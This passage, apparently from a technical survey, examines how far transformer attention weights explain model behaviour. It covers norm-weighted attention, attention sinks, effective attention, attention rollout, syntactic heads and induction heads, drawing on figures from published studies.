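Frequent words also tend to have shorter vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm and 0.06 with the weight. BERT therefore seems to discount common words by shortening their vectors rather than by attending to them less. Without special tokens and punctuation, which are themselves very frequent, the correlation is still higher for the norm (0.69) than for the weight (0.28).

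### Word alignment in translation

A measure that more accurately describes what a head adds may not better identify which words belong together. Translation provides a test, because human annotators have marked which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times with different random seeds. They linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight, did the same using the largest contribution, and compared both sets of links with the human ones.

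When a model is about to write "student" after "a", two English words are relevant, the "a" it has just read and the "student" it is about to write. Heads in early layers tended to attend to the German word for "a", and heads in later layers to "Schüler", the German source of "student". The researchers scored both kinds of link. The table gives alignment error rates, where 0 is perfect agreement with the annotators.

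| Method | Word just read, best layer | Word just read, average layer | Next word, best layer | Next word, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 29.8 | 68.5 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| Weights × norms | 25.0 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 62.9 |

Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0. The correction helped in every comparison, and also with twice as many heads. It helped mainly by removing many false links to the end-of-sentence token, which often had a large weight but a short vector.

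The best-layer figures are optimistic for both methods, since finding the best layer requires the human alignments. For the word just read, one can avoid this by choosing the layer with the largest average contribution, which also gives 25.0. The same rule gives a much worse 83.0 for the next word, so a large contribution is not a general sign that a layer aligns words. Even perfect alignment would not show that the links influenced the translation. Developers of hallucination detectors have separately tested whether the correction improves prediction by comparing raw and norm-weighted attention.

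### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token and the end-of-sentence token in translation models are attention sinks. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special beginning-of-text marker.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. If one token's value vector is close to zero, the head can attend to that token and leave the residual stream almost unchanged. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. In the paper's example, the marker has the smallest value norm and the apostrophe the largest.

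*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turned this explanation into a theorem about an artificial task. Each text begins with a marker with no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

A model with a single head must put nearly all its weight on the marker at a position where it should output zero. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens there, it would need to map them to vectors near zero. It couldn't rely on several vectors cancelling, because it must also succeed when very few tokens precede the position. But then it could not output the average of the ordinary tokens at the trigger. In a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

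The theorem shows that a sink can be necessary rather than an accident of training, though it does not show that every sink in a real model arises this way. Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks are also useful because repeated mixing across many layers can make the vectors at different positions too similar, and sinks slow this down. When they replaced one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the model without the beginning marker than with it. This result is suggestive, but removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input.

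Attention sinks are very common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3.

| Model | Heads with a sink, ordinary text | Heads with a sink, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% |

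Most sinks persist in random sequences, which is strong evidence that the attention does not depend on what the first token means. Sinks also do not require a special marker, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports them in models without one. In the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 80% of heads, and nearly 80% of all attention in a typical prompt went to the first token. These are all open models from 2024 or earlier. Companies that keep a model's parameters private usually keep its attention maps private too, so there are no comparable figures for many of the most capable models. But the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) finds the same pattern across language, vision and multimodal architectures.

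Ignoring the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 can make an almost inactive head appear to show a strong relation between tokens. If a head gives 0.99 to the first token, 0.008 to "dog" and 0.002 to "the", rescaling raises the weight of "dog" to 0.8. Weighting by norms avoids this problem because it shrinks the first token's contribution without inflating the others.

### Architectures with fewer sinks

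If heads use sinks to do nothing, they should need fewer sinks when they have another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate that multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1:

oᵢ′ = gᵢ ⊙ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The model computes gᵢ from the vector at the receiving position i, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, also predicted text slightly better than the same models without gates.

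Dropping the requirement that weights sum to 1 can also prevent sinks. Gu and colleagues computed each weight separately with a sigmoid function and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Ran-Milo proved that attention with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero, can solve the trigger task with no weight on the marker. He also notes that sinks do not appear in models built on Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer.

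A gate makes attention weights less informative in one respect, even though attention maps without sinks look easier to read. If the gate is closed, a weight of 0.9 on "dog" contributes almost nothing to the head's output. The corrected measure for a gated head is therefore the norm of αᵢⱼ(gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ)W_O, which includes the gate. Applying the 2020 formula unchanged overstates what such a head adds.

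Gating may also leave behind a different kind of sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. They look alike in an attention map but differ in the norms of their value vectors. Some sinks had less than a fifth of the usual value norm, and setting their value vectors to zero changed little. Others had ordinary norms and sent much the same vector to many positions, and removing them substantially changed the later representations.

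When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, the do-nothing sinks disappeared (from 0.25 per image to 0.00), but the broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding a separate pathway for information that every position needs, with a penalty for sending it through attention, reduced the broadcasting sinks to 0.53. The same shift may not occur in language models, where Qiu and colleagues found little attention left on the first token. But sinks in models that combine images and text may not always be idle either. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink in these models encodes global information that shapes the output.

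A corrected weight can be large even when little of the contribution it measures is specific to the input. Broadcasting sinks made large contributions, but replacing a sink's value vector with one from a different image made much less difference than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. To find out what a head does with a particular text, a researcher might therefore subtract what it usually does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) computes an average contribution and measures how far the head departs from it. Larger departures were associated with greater reliance on information in the prompt.

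### Contributions that cancel

A norm is a length and has no direction. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, with invented numbers:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | (−2, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The contributions of A and B cancel, so the head's output is (0, 0.2), exactly what C contributed. Yet C's contribution has the smallest norm, and converting the norms into shares would credit it with only 11% of the output. The ranking by norm correctly reflects that removing A's contribution alone would change the output more than removing C's, but it doesn't show what the output consists of.

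The same problem arises between heads. One head may add a vector that another subtracts, so Kobayashi and colleagues sum a token's contributions across all heads in a layer before taking the norm. This accounts for cancellation among a single token's contributions, but not between the contributions of different tokens.

### The missing sign

Direction also determines whether a contribution raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. The corrected measure can't show this because, like the weight itself, it is never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative. Both raw and norm-weighted attention gave the two phrases positive scores, as if the praise had supported the negative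 classification.

To measure how often this happens, they take the token with the largest score in absolute value, x*, remove it, and compute the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

ΔC = C(x) − C(x without x*)

If the token supported the prediction, removing it should lower the confidence and ΔC should be positive. The explanation fails when its score for x* has the opposite sign to ΔC. Attention weights fail when the model becomes more confident after losing the token with the most attention. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a blank. The table gives the share of failures.

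| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × norm | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Weight × gradient of the weight | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Weight × gradient, combined across layers | – | 21.2% |

The simpler models were mostly recurrent or convolutional text classifiers. In the transformers, attention weights were barely better than random scores, and correcting for the norm helped only a little. However, the only two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, and the scores for the first two attention methods came only from the last attention layer. The result may not hold for a language model or for earlier layers.

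The test ignores the size of ΔC, so many of the most attended tokens behind the 45% failure rate may have been irrelevant to the prediction rather than strong evidence against it. If the most attended token were a sink with almost no effect, removing it might raise the confidence about as often as lower it, and the explanation would fail about half the time.

Another experiment in the same work helps separate the two problems. On one set of image questions, raw attention failed 40% of the time. Multiplying each weight by the sign of its gradient reduced this to 27%, using only the gradient's size reduced it to 25%, and using the full gradient reduced it to 6%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation must be able to identify the direction of a token's effect. That seems right, but the gradient's size helped just as much as its sign, and it can only have done so by changing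 which token ranked first. Raw attention failed partly because it has no sign and partly because it ranked the wrong tokens first, and norms can improve only the ranking.

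## Whether a position in a deep layer still stands for its word

A heatmap labels its rows and columns with the words of the text, but a head computes its weights from the vectors at those words' positions. Suppose word 7 is "Labradoodle", word 3 is "dog", and a head in layer 20 gives a large weight from position 7 to position 3. Each of the 19 earlier layers may have added content from elsewhere in the text to the vectors at these positions. If the vector at position 3 now mostly represents the sentence around "dog", the large weight doesn't show that the model has related the two words.

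Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, listed more than a dozen works that had assumed, without checking, that each position keeps the identity of its word. They tested this assumption on the 12-layer BERT-base model. They also pointed out that even if the assumption were true, part of a head's weights may have no effect on its output.

### Different weights with the same output

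A head's output is a weighted sum of transformed value vectors. If a text has more tokens than these vectors have independent directions, some changes to the weights leave the output the same. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number, for example 1, 2 and 3 in a text of three tokens.

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2 |

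The rest of the model receives only the output, which is the same in both cases, but a heatmap would highlight the middle token in one and the outer tokens in the other.

Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors of n tokens, and let d be the head dimension, which is the length of a value vector. The rank of T is at most d, so the weight changes that do not affect the output form a space of at least n − d dimensions, the left null space of T. The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes at most one more dimension. They must not be negative either, but softmax weights are always above zero, so any small enough change keeps them positive. BERT-base has a head dimension of 64 and accepts up to 512 tokens. For a text of that length, the weights could change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

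Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that lies in this null space:

A⊥ = A − projection of A onto the left null space of T

They call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). It produces the correct output of 2, but it doesn't sum to 1, and in other cases some of its entries are negative. It also ranks the third token highest, even though that token received only a third of the middle token's weight in the first row. With a single dimension, effective attention is always proportional to the values themselves, so its ranking of the tokens doesn't depend on the weights. The effect is less extreme in real heads, but effective attention still mixes information about the weights with information about the vectors. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises effective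 attention because it is not a probability distribution, and proposes a different projection that is one.

In BERT, effective attention is identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two diverge as texts get longer. Like weighting by norms, effective attention removes the peak on the separator token in the middle layers. In one passage about the children of military families, most of the raw attention in a layer 4 head was on special tokens and nearby words. Effective attention showed a link between the verb "make" and a "them" 48 positions away, which refers to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from one example.

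The proof shows that the output does not determine the attention weights, although anyone with access to a running model can still read them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. Alternative weights would have to come from some set of queries and keys, and the length of the key vectors limits which weights are possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same objection to adversarial weights. The objection weakens the claim that the model could have attended differently, but it does not weaken the case for effective attention, because part of the computed weights may still have had no effect.

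### Recovering a word from a deep layer

To test whether positions keep their words, Brunner and colleagues passed 408 pairs of sentences through BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn the vector at a position back into the vector that entered the model there. They checked which input token from the same text was closest to the result. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. The map for the last layer recovered 93% of the tokens.

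Choosing the input vector closest to the deep one, without a trained map, identified tokens well up to layer 4 and steadily worse after that. When Brunner and colleagues applied a map trained on layer 1 to layers 11 and 12, it recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens. The information about the word therefore mostly survives, but the model encodes it differently at different depths.

This test is easier than it sounds because the map only has to pick out the right token from one text, not from BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also encode position, so the map could succeed partly by recovering where the token stood. Brunner and colleagues reply that tokens remain recoverable in every layer, even though BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, according to earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but Brunner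 and colleagues did not repeat the test without the position encoding.

A more recent theorem appears to settle the question for models that generate text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard model of this kind almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last position. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt one token at a time from the vectors at all its positions, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector.

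But the theorem doesn't help with heatmaps, because if the last vector identifies the whole prompt, then the vector at position 7 stands for words 1 to 6 as much as for word 7. A vector may also identify a word in principle without holding it in a usable form. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A head cannot search over candidate words. It forms its queries and keys by multiplying each vector by a fixed matrix, so Brunner and colleagues' linear map is much closer to what a head could use.

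A position sometimes comes to stand for something larger than its token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an experiment on the language model Llama2-7B in which researchers split ordinary words into pieces, so that "cats" might end in the separate token "ts". The vector at the last piece came to represent the whole word, most often around layers 16 and 17, and less often after that. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, classifiers became worse at reading individual tokens from the vector at the last token of a multi-token word or name. For the subjects of factual statements, this happened only at the last token. A large weight on "ts" in a middle layer may therefore show a relation to "cats", even though the heatmap labels the position only "ts".

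### How much comes from other words

A vector can still identify its word when most of its content comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing by computing gradients, which show how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token. They converted the gradients' sizes into shares that sum to 100%.

| BERT layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
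|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If sensitivity were spread equally over the 58 tokens, each would have a 1.7% share. In the last layer, a position's own token still has about six times that, but nearly 90% of the sensitivity is to other tokens. These shares measure sensitivity, not content, and like the norms of value vectors, they ignore direction. They are still good evidence that a deep vector depends heavily on context.

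Most of that context comes from nearby words. Adjacent words have the most influence at every depth, although distant words gain influence in later layers. The positions of nouns, verbs and adjectives also retain more of the original word than those of prepositions, articles and pronouns. In a late layer, an attention weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" is therefore more likely to reflect the words themselves than a weight on "the" or "her" is.

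In the last layer, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions, but the linear map failed to recover the word at only 7%. So a word can be recovered even when its context outweighs it. This shows that a head could use the word's identity, but the head may be responding to the context part of the vector instead, in which case the heatmap's label would be wrong.

### The claim that token identity is lost

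Abdelhalim and colleagues are much more negative in "LLMs Explain't", concluding that vectors in deeper layers no longer correspond cleanly to tokens and that the relations people see in attention maps are artefacts of mixing. They were testing whether attention heads link specific terms to general ones, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". They report that the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers, and that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured when they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions.

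They give no numbers for either result. They describe the attention findings in two short paragraphs and do not report how much similarity dropped, which models it dropped in, or any measure of how structured the maps were. The only attention map they print is an example from BERT, and their tables cover only embeddings and the datasets used to test them.

The drop in similarity does not show that identity is lost, though the drop itself is plausible because Brunner and colleagues found something similar when they looked up tokens without a trained map. Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). Each vector now has a cosine similarity of zero with its original, yet rotating them back recovers both. BERT's layers do more than rotate vectors, but a linear map still recovered 93% of the tokens, so it is more accurate to call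 token identity in BERT "mixed" than "lost".

Abdelhalim and colleagues attribute the loss to attention blending the vectors, and to the feed-forward step and layer normalisation then changing them nonlinearly. Both effects are real, but neither implies that information disappears. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers models with all of these components.

The shuffling result could be more damaging, because a map that looks equally convincing for scrambled text is poor evidence of a relation in the original. However, scrambled text contains the same words, so if a head links "Labradoodle" to "dog" wherever they appear, that structure should survive shuffling, and its survival would support the relational reading. Other structure does not depend on the words, such as the attention sinks that Gu and colleagues found even in random sequences. To separate these possibilities, a researcher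 would need to mark the relations in the text and measure how well the maps match them before and after shuffling. Without that measurement, the result is a reasonable warning against judging maps by eye, but it does not show that the original maps were wrong.

### Tracing weights back to the input

If deep positions contain mixtures of words, one remedy is to work out what each mixture contains. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to estimate this from the weights alone, called attention rollout. It averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer into one matrix W, then mixes this with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

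A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices across layers, A₂A₁ for two layers, gives an estimate of how much of each input token has reached each position.

This example uses "Anna hurt herself" again, with new invented weights for a model that reads from left to right. Each cell lists the weights on "Anna", "hurt" and "herself" in that order.

| Position | Attention weights | Mixed with the identity |
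|---|---|---|
| Anna, layer 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| hurt, layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| herself, layer 1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
| herself, layer 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

In layer 2, "herself" gives "hurt" eight times as much weight as "Anna". But the vector at "hurt" already contains some of "Anna", and so does the vector at "herself". Rollout adds up every path:

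- Anna: 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.32
- hurt: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.295
- herself: 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385

"Anna" now comes out slightly ahead of "hurt".

This calculation treats each weight as the proportion of information passed between two positions. It ignores the lengths of the value vectors, any cancellation between them, and the feed-forward step. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. Kobayashi and colleagues had estimated that only 18.8% of the vector leaving BERT's attention part comes from other positions. If the example uses 0.2 W + 0.8 I instead, "Anna" gets 0.11 and "hurt" gets 0.17, so the order reverses. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrices propagate, and does not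 claim that they describe how the hidden vectors change.

In models that read from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there, and the first token accumulates a large share over many layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. They developed rollout on a model without the left-to-right restriction.

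The main test in "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" used a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model needs to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". The test replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by the effect on the probability of the correct answer. This ranking was compared with the attention of the classification token. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

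Raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69, almost as high as rollout in the last. In layers 2 to 5, the correlation for raw attention was between −0.11 and 0.20. We would expect this if mixing were the main problem, because in the first layer each position still holds only its own word and its place in the text. But when Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, rollout in the last layer had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

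### Rollout in larger models

Later tests were mostly unfavourable. "Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers" repeats the placeholder test on BERT-base, using sentences in which a known word determines the correct form of another. Rollout of raw attention had a correlation of −0.10 with the effect of replacing words, and −0.07 after BERT was fine-tuned for the task. The researchers then applied rollout to their own measure, Value Zeroing, in place of attention weights. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vectors to zero, runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward step, and records how far each output vector moves. The correlations rose to 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. These are still low, but they suggest that much of rollout's weakness comes from the weights it multiplies.

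Predicting errors is a less demanding use, because the scores need not describe influence correctly. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, used rollout to detect hallucinated answers from six language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They started from RAUQ, an existing method that gives each generated token a confidence score:

cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave the token, aₜ is its attention to the previous token, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Low confidence across the answer counts as a sign of hallucination. The original method takes aₜ from one selected head per layer. Hajji and colleagues also tried rollout and the average over heads. The table gives the AUROC over all their datasets combined.

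| Model | One head | Average of heads | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Falcon-10B | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.764 |

Rollout improved on the original method for five of the six models, but by less than 0.01. Nearly all of that gain came from averaging the heads, and multiplying the layers added at most 0.002. On questions about passages that contradict themselves, rollout lowered Qwen's score from 0.709 to 0.685. Hajji and colleagues chose α using several of the same datasets, which makes all the RAUQ scores somewhat optimistic. Their detector scores whole answers, so the results do not show whether rollout could locate a hallucinated span.

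Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appeared in a short passage. They ranked the passage's words by importance and scored how close to the top the answer came, with 1 being perfect. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 of random scores, while an attribution method called AttnLRP scored 0.565. They suggest that rollout adds up too many weak paths and that the vectors at different positions become too alike in deep models. The attention weight that accumulates on the first token may also have contributed to rollout's low score.

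Their own method, MACS, scored 0.601 using only attention weights. For each word in the passage, it takes the largest attention weight that any head in a layer assigns from the position generating the answer to the word's position, then multiplies these weights across layers. Averaging the heads instead still gave 0.570, so averaging cannot explain rollout's poor result. On a test that hid words from the model and measured how much its answer changed, MACS scored 0.315, close to AttnLRP's 0.323, while rollout scored 0.082.

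MACS does not correct for mixing. It treats position 3 as word 3 in every layer, an assumption that Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to avoid. Its success in one model, on passages averaging 169 tokens, suggests that token identity has not disappeared by the middle layers, because half of the factors that MACS multiplies would then refer to the wrong words. This does not prove that each position keeps its word.

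## Attention heads whose relations were tested by intervention

Some attention heads give their largest weight to one kind of token so regularly that researchers have named them for it. A few heads in BERT seem to follow grammar, and heads in newer models seem to continue repeated phrases or copy facts out of long documents. The main evidence for the grammatical heads is that their attention weights match human annotation. For the other two kinds, researchers have also removed the heads and measured what the model could no longer do.

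### Heads that match grammatical relations

In a dependency analysis, every word but one attaches to another word in the sentence, its parent. In "the dog ate an old bone", "bone" attaches to "ate" as its direct object, and "old" attaches to "bone". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of the 144 heads in BERT-base as a ready-made parser, taking the other word that received the most weight as the head's prediction for a given word. For each relation, it reported the best head alongside a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) applied much the same method to the 384 heads of BERT-large and also tested a BERT with random parameters. The table gives accuracies in percent.

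| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed distance | BERT-large, best head | Fixed distance | Random BERT, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("an" to "bone") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object ("bone" to "ate") | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Auxiliary ("has" to "eaten") | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| Adjective ("old" to "bone") | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
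| Subject ("dog" to "ate") | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adverb ("often" to "eats") | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The two studies used different texts and slightly different scoring, so scores should be compared only within a study. The direct-object heads are impressive because no rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance scores close to them. The adjective heads are much less impressive. For compound nouns such as "stone wall", the best head in BERT-base scored 70.4%, while always picking the next word scored 70.2%. Five heads in BERT-base put more than half their attention on the next token, and on many sentences a heatmap of such a head would look like a grammatical analysis.

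The sheer number of heads doesn't explain these matches, since the best heads of the random BERT stayed below 17% on all six relations.

One head in BERT-base also links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct antecedent for 65% of mentions, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word, and 69% for a simple rule-based system. But no single head parses whole sentences. The best one found the grammatical parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier on the weights of all the heads, together with word vectors, and it reached 77%. So the heads' weights together contain a lot of grammatical information, but extracting it takes training on annotated sentences.

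None of this shows that BERT uses the relations. A head that links "bone" to "ate" adds something from "ate" to the vector at "bone", but later layers may not use the addition, or may get the same information from elsewhere in the model. The head may also respond to something that usually accompanies the relation, such as being the nearest verb. Neither study removed the heads it had identified. A relation's absence from the attention maps doesn't show that BERT lacks it either, because earlier tests of BERT's vectors and outputs had found more syntactic knowledge than Htut and colleagues could recover from the maps.

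Researchers test whether a model uses a head by ablation, which means removing the head and measuring the change in the model's output. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Another replaces it with the head's average output, so that later layers are less likely to receive vectors unlike those they normally process. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that with either version, if two heads do the same job, removing one may change little, although removing both would change a lot. A large effect is therefore more informative than a small one, but it needs a control, since removing any fifty heads might damage a model.

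### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins "Marta Okoye sang and Marta". A model with no information about this singer can still predict that the next word is "Okoye", because "Okoye" followed "Marta" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the heads that make this kind of prediction. It defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where neither grammar nor meaning can guide the prediction. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and its output must make the model more likely to predict that token next.

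The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the example, with each word as one token, it works as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The position of "Okoye" now also holds information about "Marta".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its keys from this copied information. At the second "Marta", it forms a query from the current token.
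3. The query matches the key at "Okoye", so that position gets the largest weight.
4. The value vector and output matrix carry the identity of "Okoye" to the current position and raise its probability as the next token.

| Position | Token | Token represented in the induction head's key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta | none |
| 2 | Okoye | Marta |
| 3 | sang | Okoye |
| 4 | and | sang |
| 5 | Marta (query: Marta) | and |

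A heatmap of this head would show a strong line from "Marta" to "Okoye" because of the word that came before "Okoye". A reader might wrongly conclude that the head links first names to surnames. Olsson and colleagues note that information about the attended token itself is nearly irrelevant to where an induction head attends. The head can work only because information mixes between positions, which also makes heatmaps of deep layers hard to read.

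Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads drive much of in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss (the penalty for assigning the correct token a low probability) between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Some predictions got worse, such as that of "Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter".

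The timing could be a coincidence, or a third development could have caused both changes. Removing heads gives better evidence, and in small models with up to six attention layers and no feed-forward layers, it suggested that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider the result only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, where heads can contribute indirectly, and they did not remove heads from their large models.

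*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing all the induction heads from three language models while they learned artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect in any of the models.

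*Beyond Semantics* (2025) provides less clear-cut evidence. It compared removing induction heads with removing random heads in four models, at four head counts per model, and measured the probability of the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. Removing induction heads lowered this probability more than removing random heads in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but the median difference was only 0.000035. Removing 50 or 100 random heads also sometimes disturbed the output considerably.

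### Why an induction head attends where it does

Removing a head shows that the model needs it, but not why its weights fall where they do. Olsson and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the architecture. If what matters is a key that contains the previous token, then a model that gets such keys for free should not need the earlier head. They let each head blend every key with the one before it:

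kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a blending weight s, between 0 and 1, for each head. Ordinary one-layer models have no earlier layer to supply the information and never develop induction heads or much in-context learning. With blended keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. These results support the proposed mechanism much more directly than a heatmap could, though the effect was clearest in small models.

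In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that use positions instead. An earlier head attends from the second "Marta" to the first and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The match would depend on where the first "Marta" stood, but the attention map would still show a line from "Marta" to "Okoye", so the two mechanisms can't be told apart from the map alone.

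Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues explain how training produces the parameters an induction head needs in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). For a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer, they proved that training can change the parameters along only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, just three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the training time until it appeared grew with the square of the text's length. Few attention patterns have been explained this completely, though the explanation so far covers only a very simple model.

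### Retrieval heads

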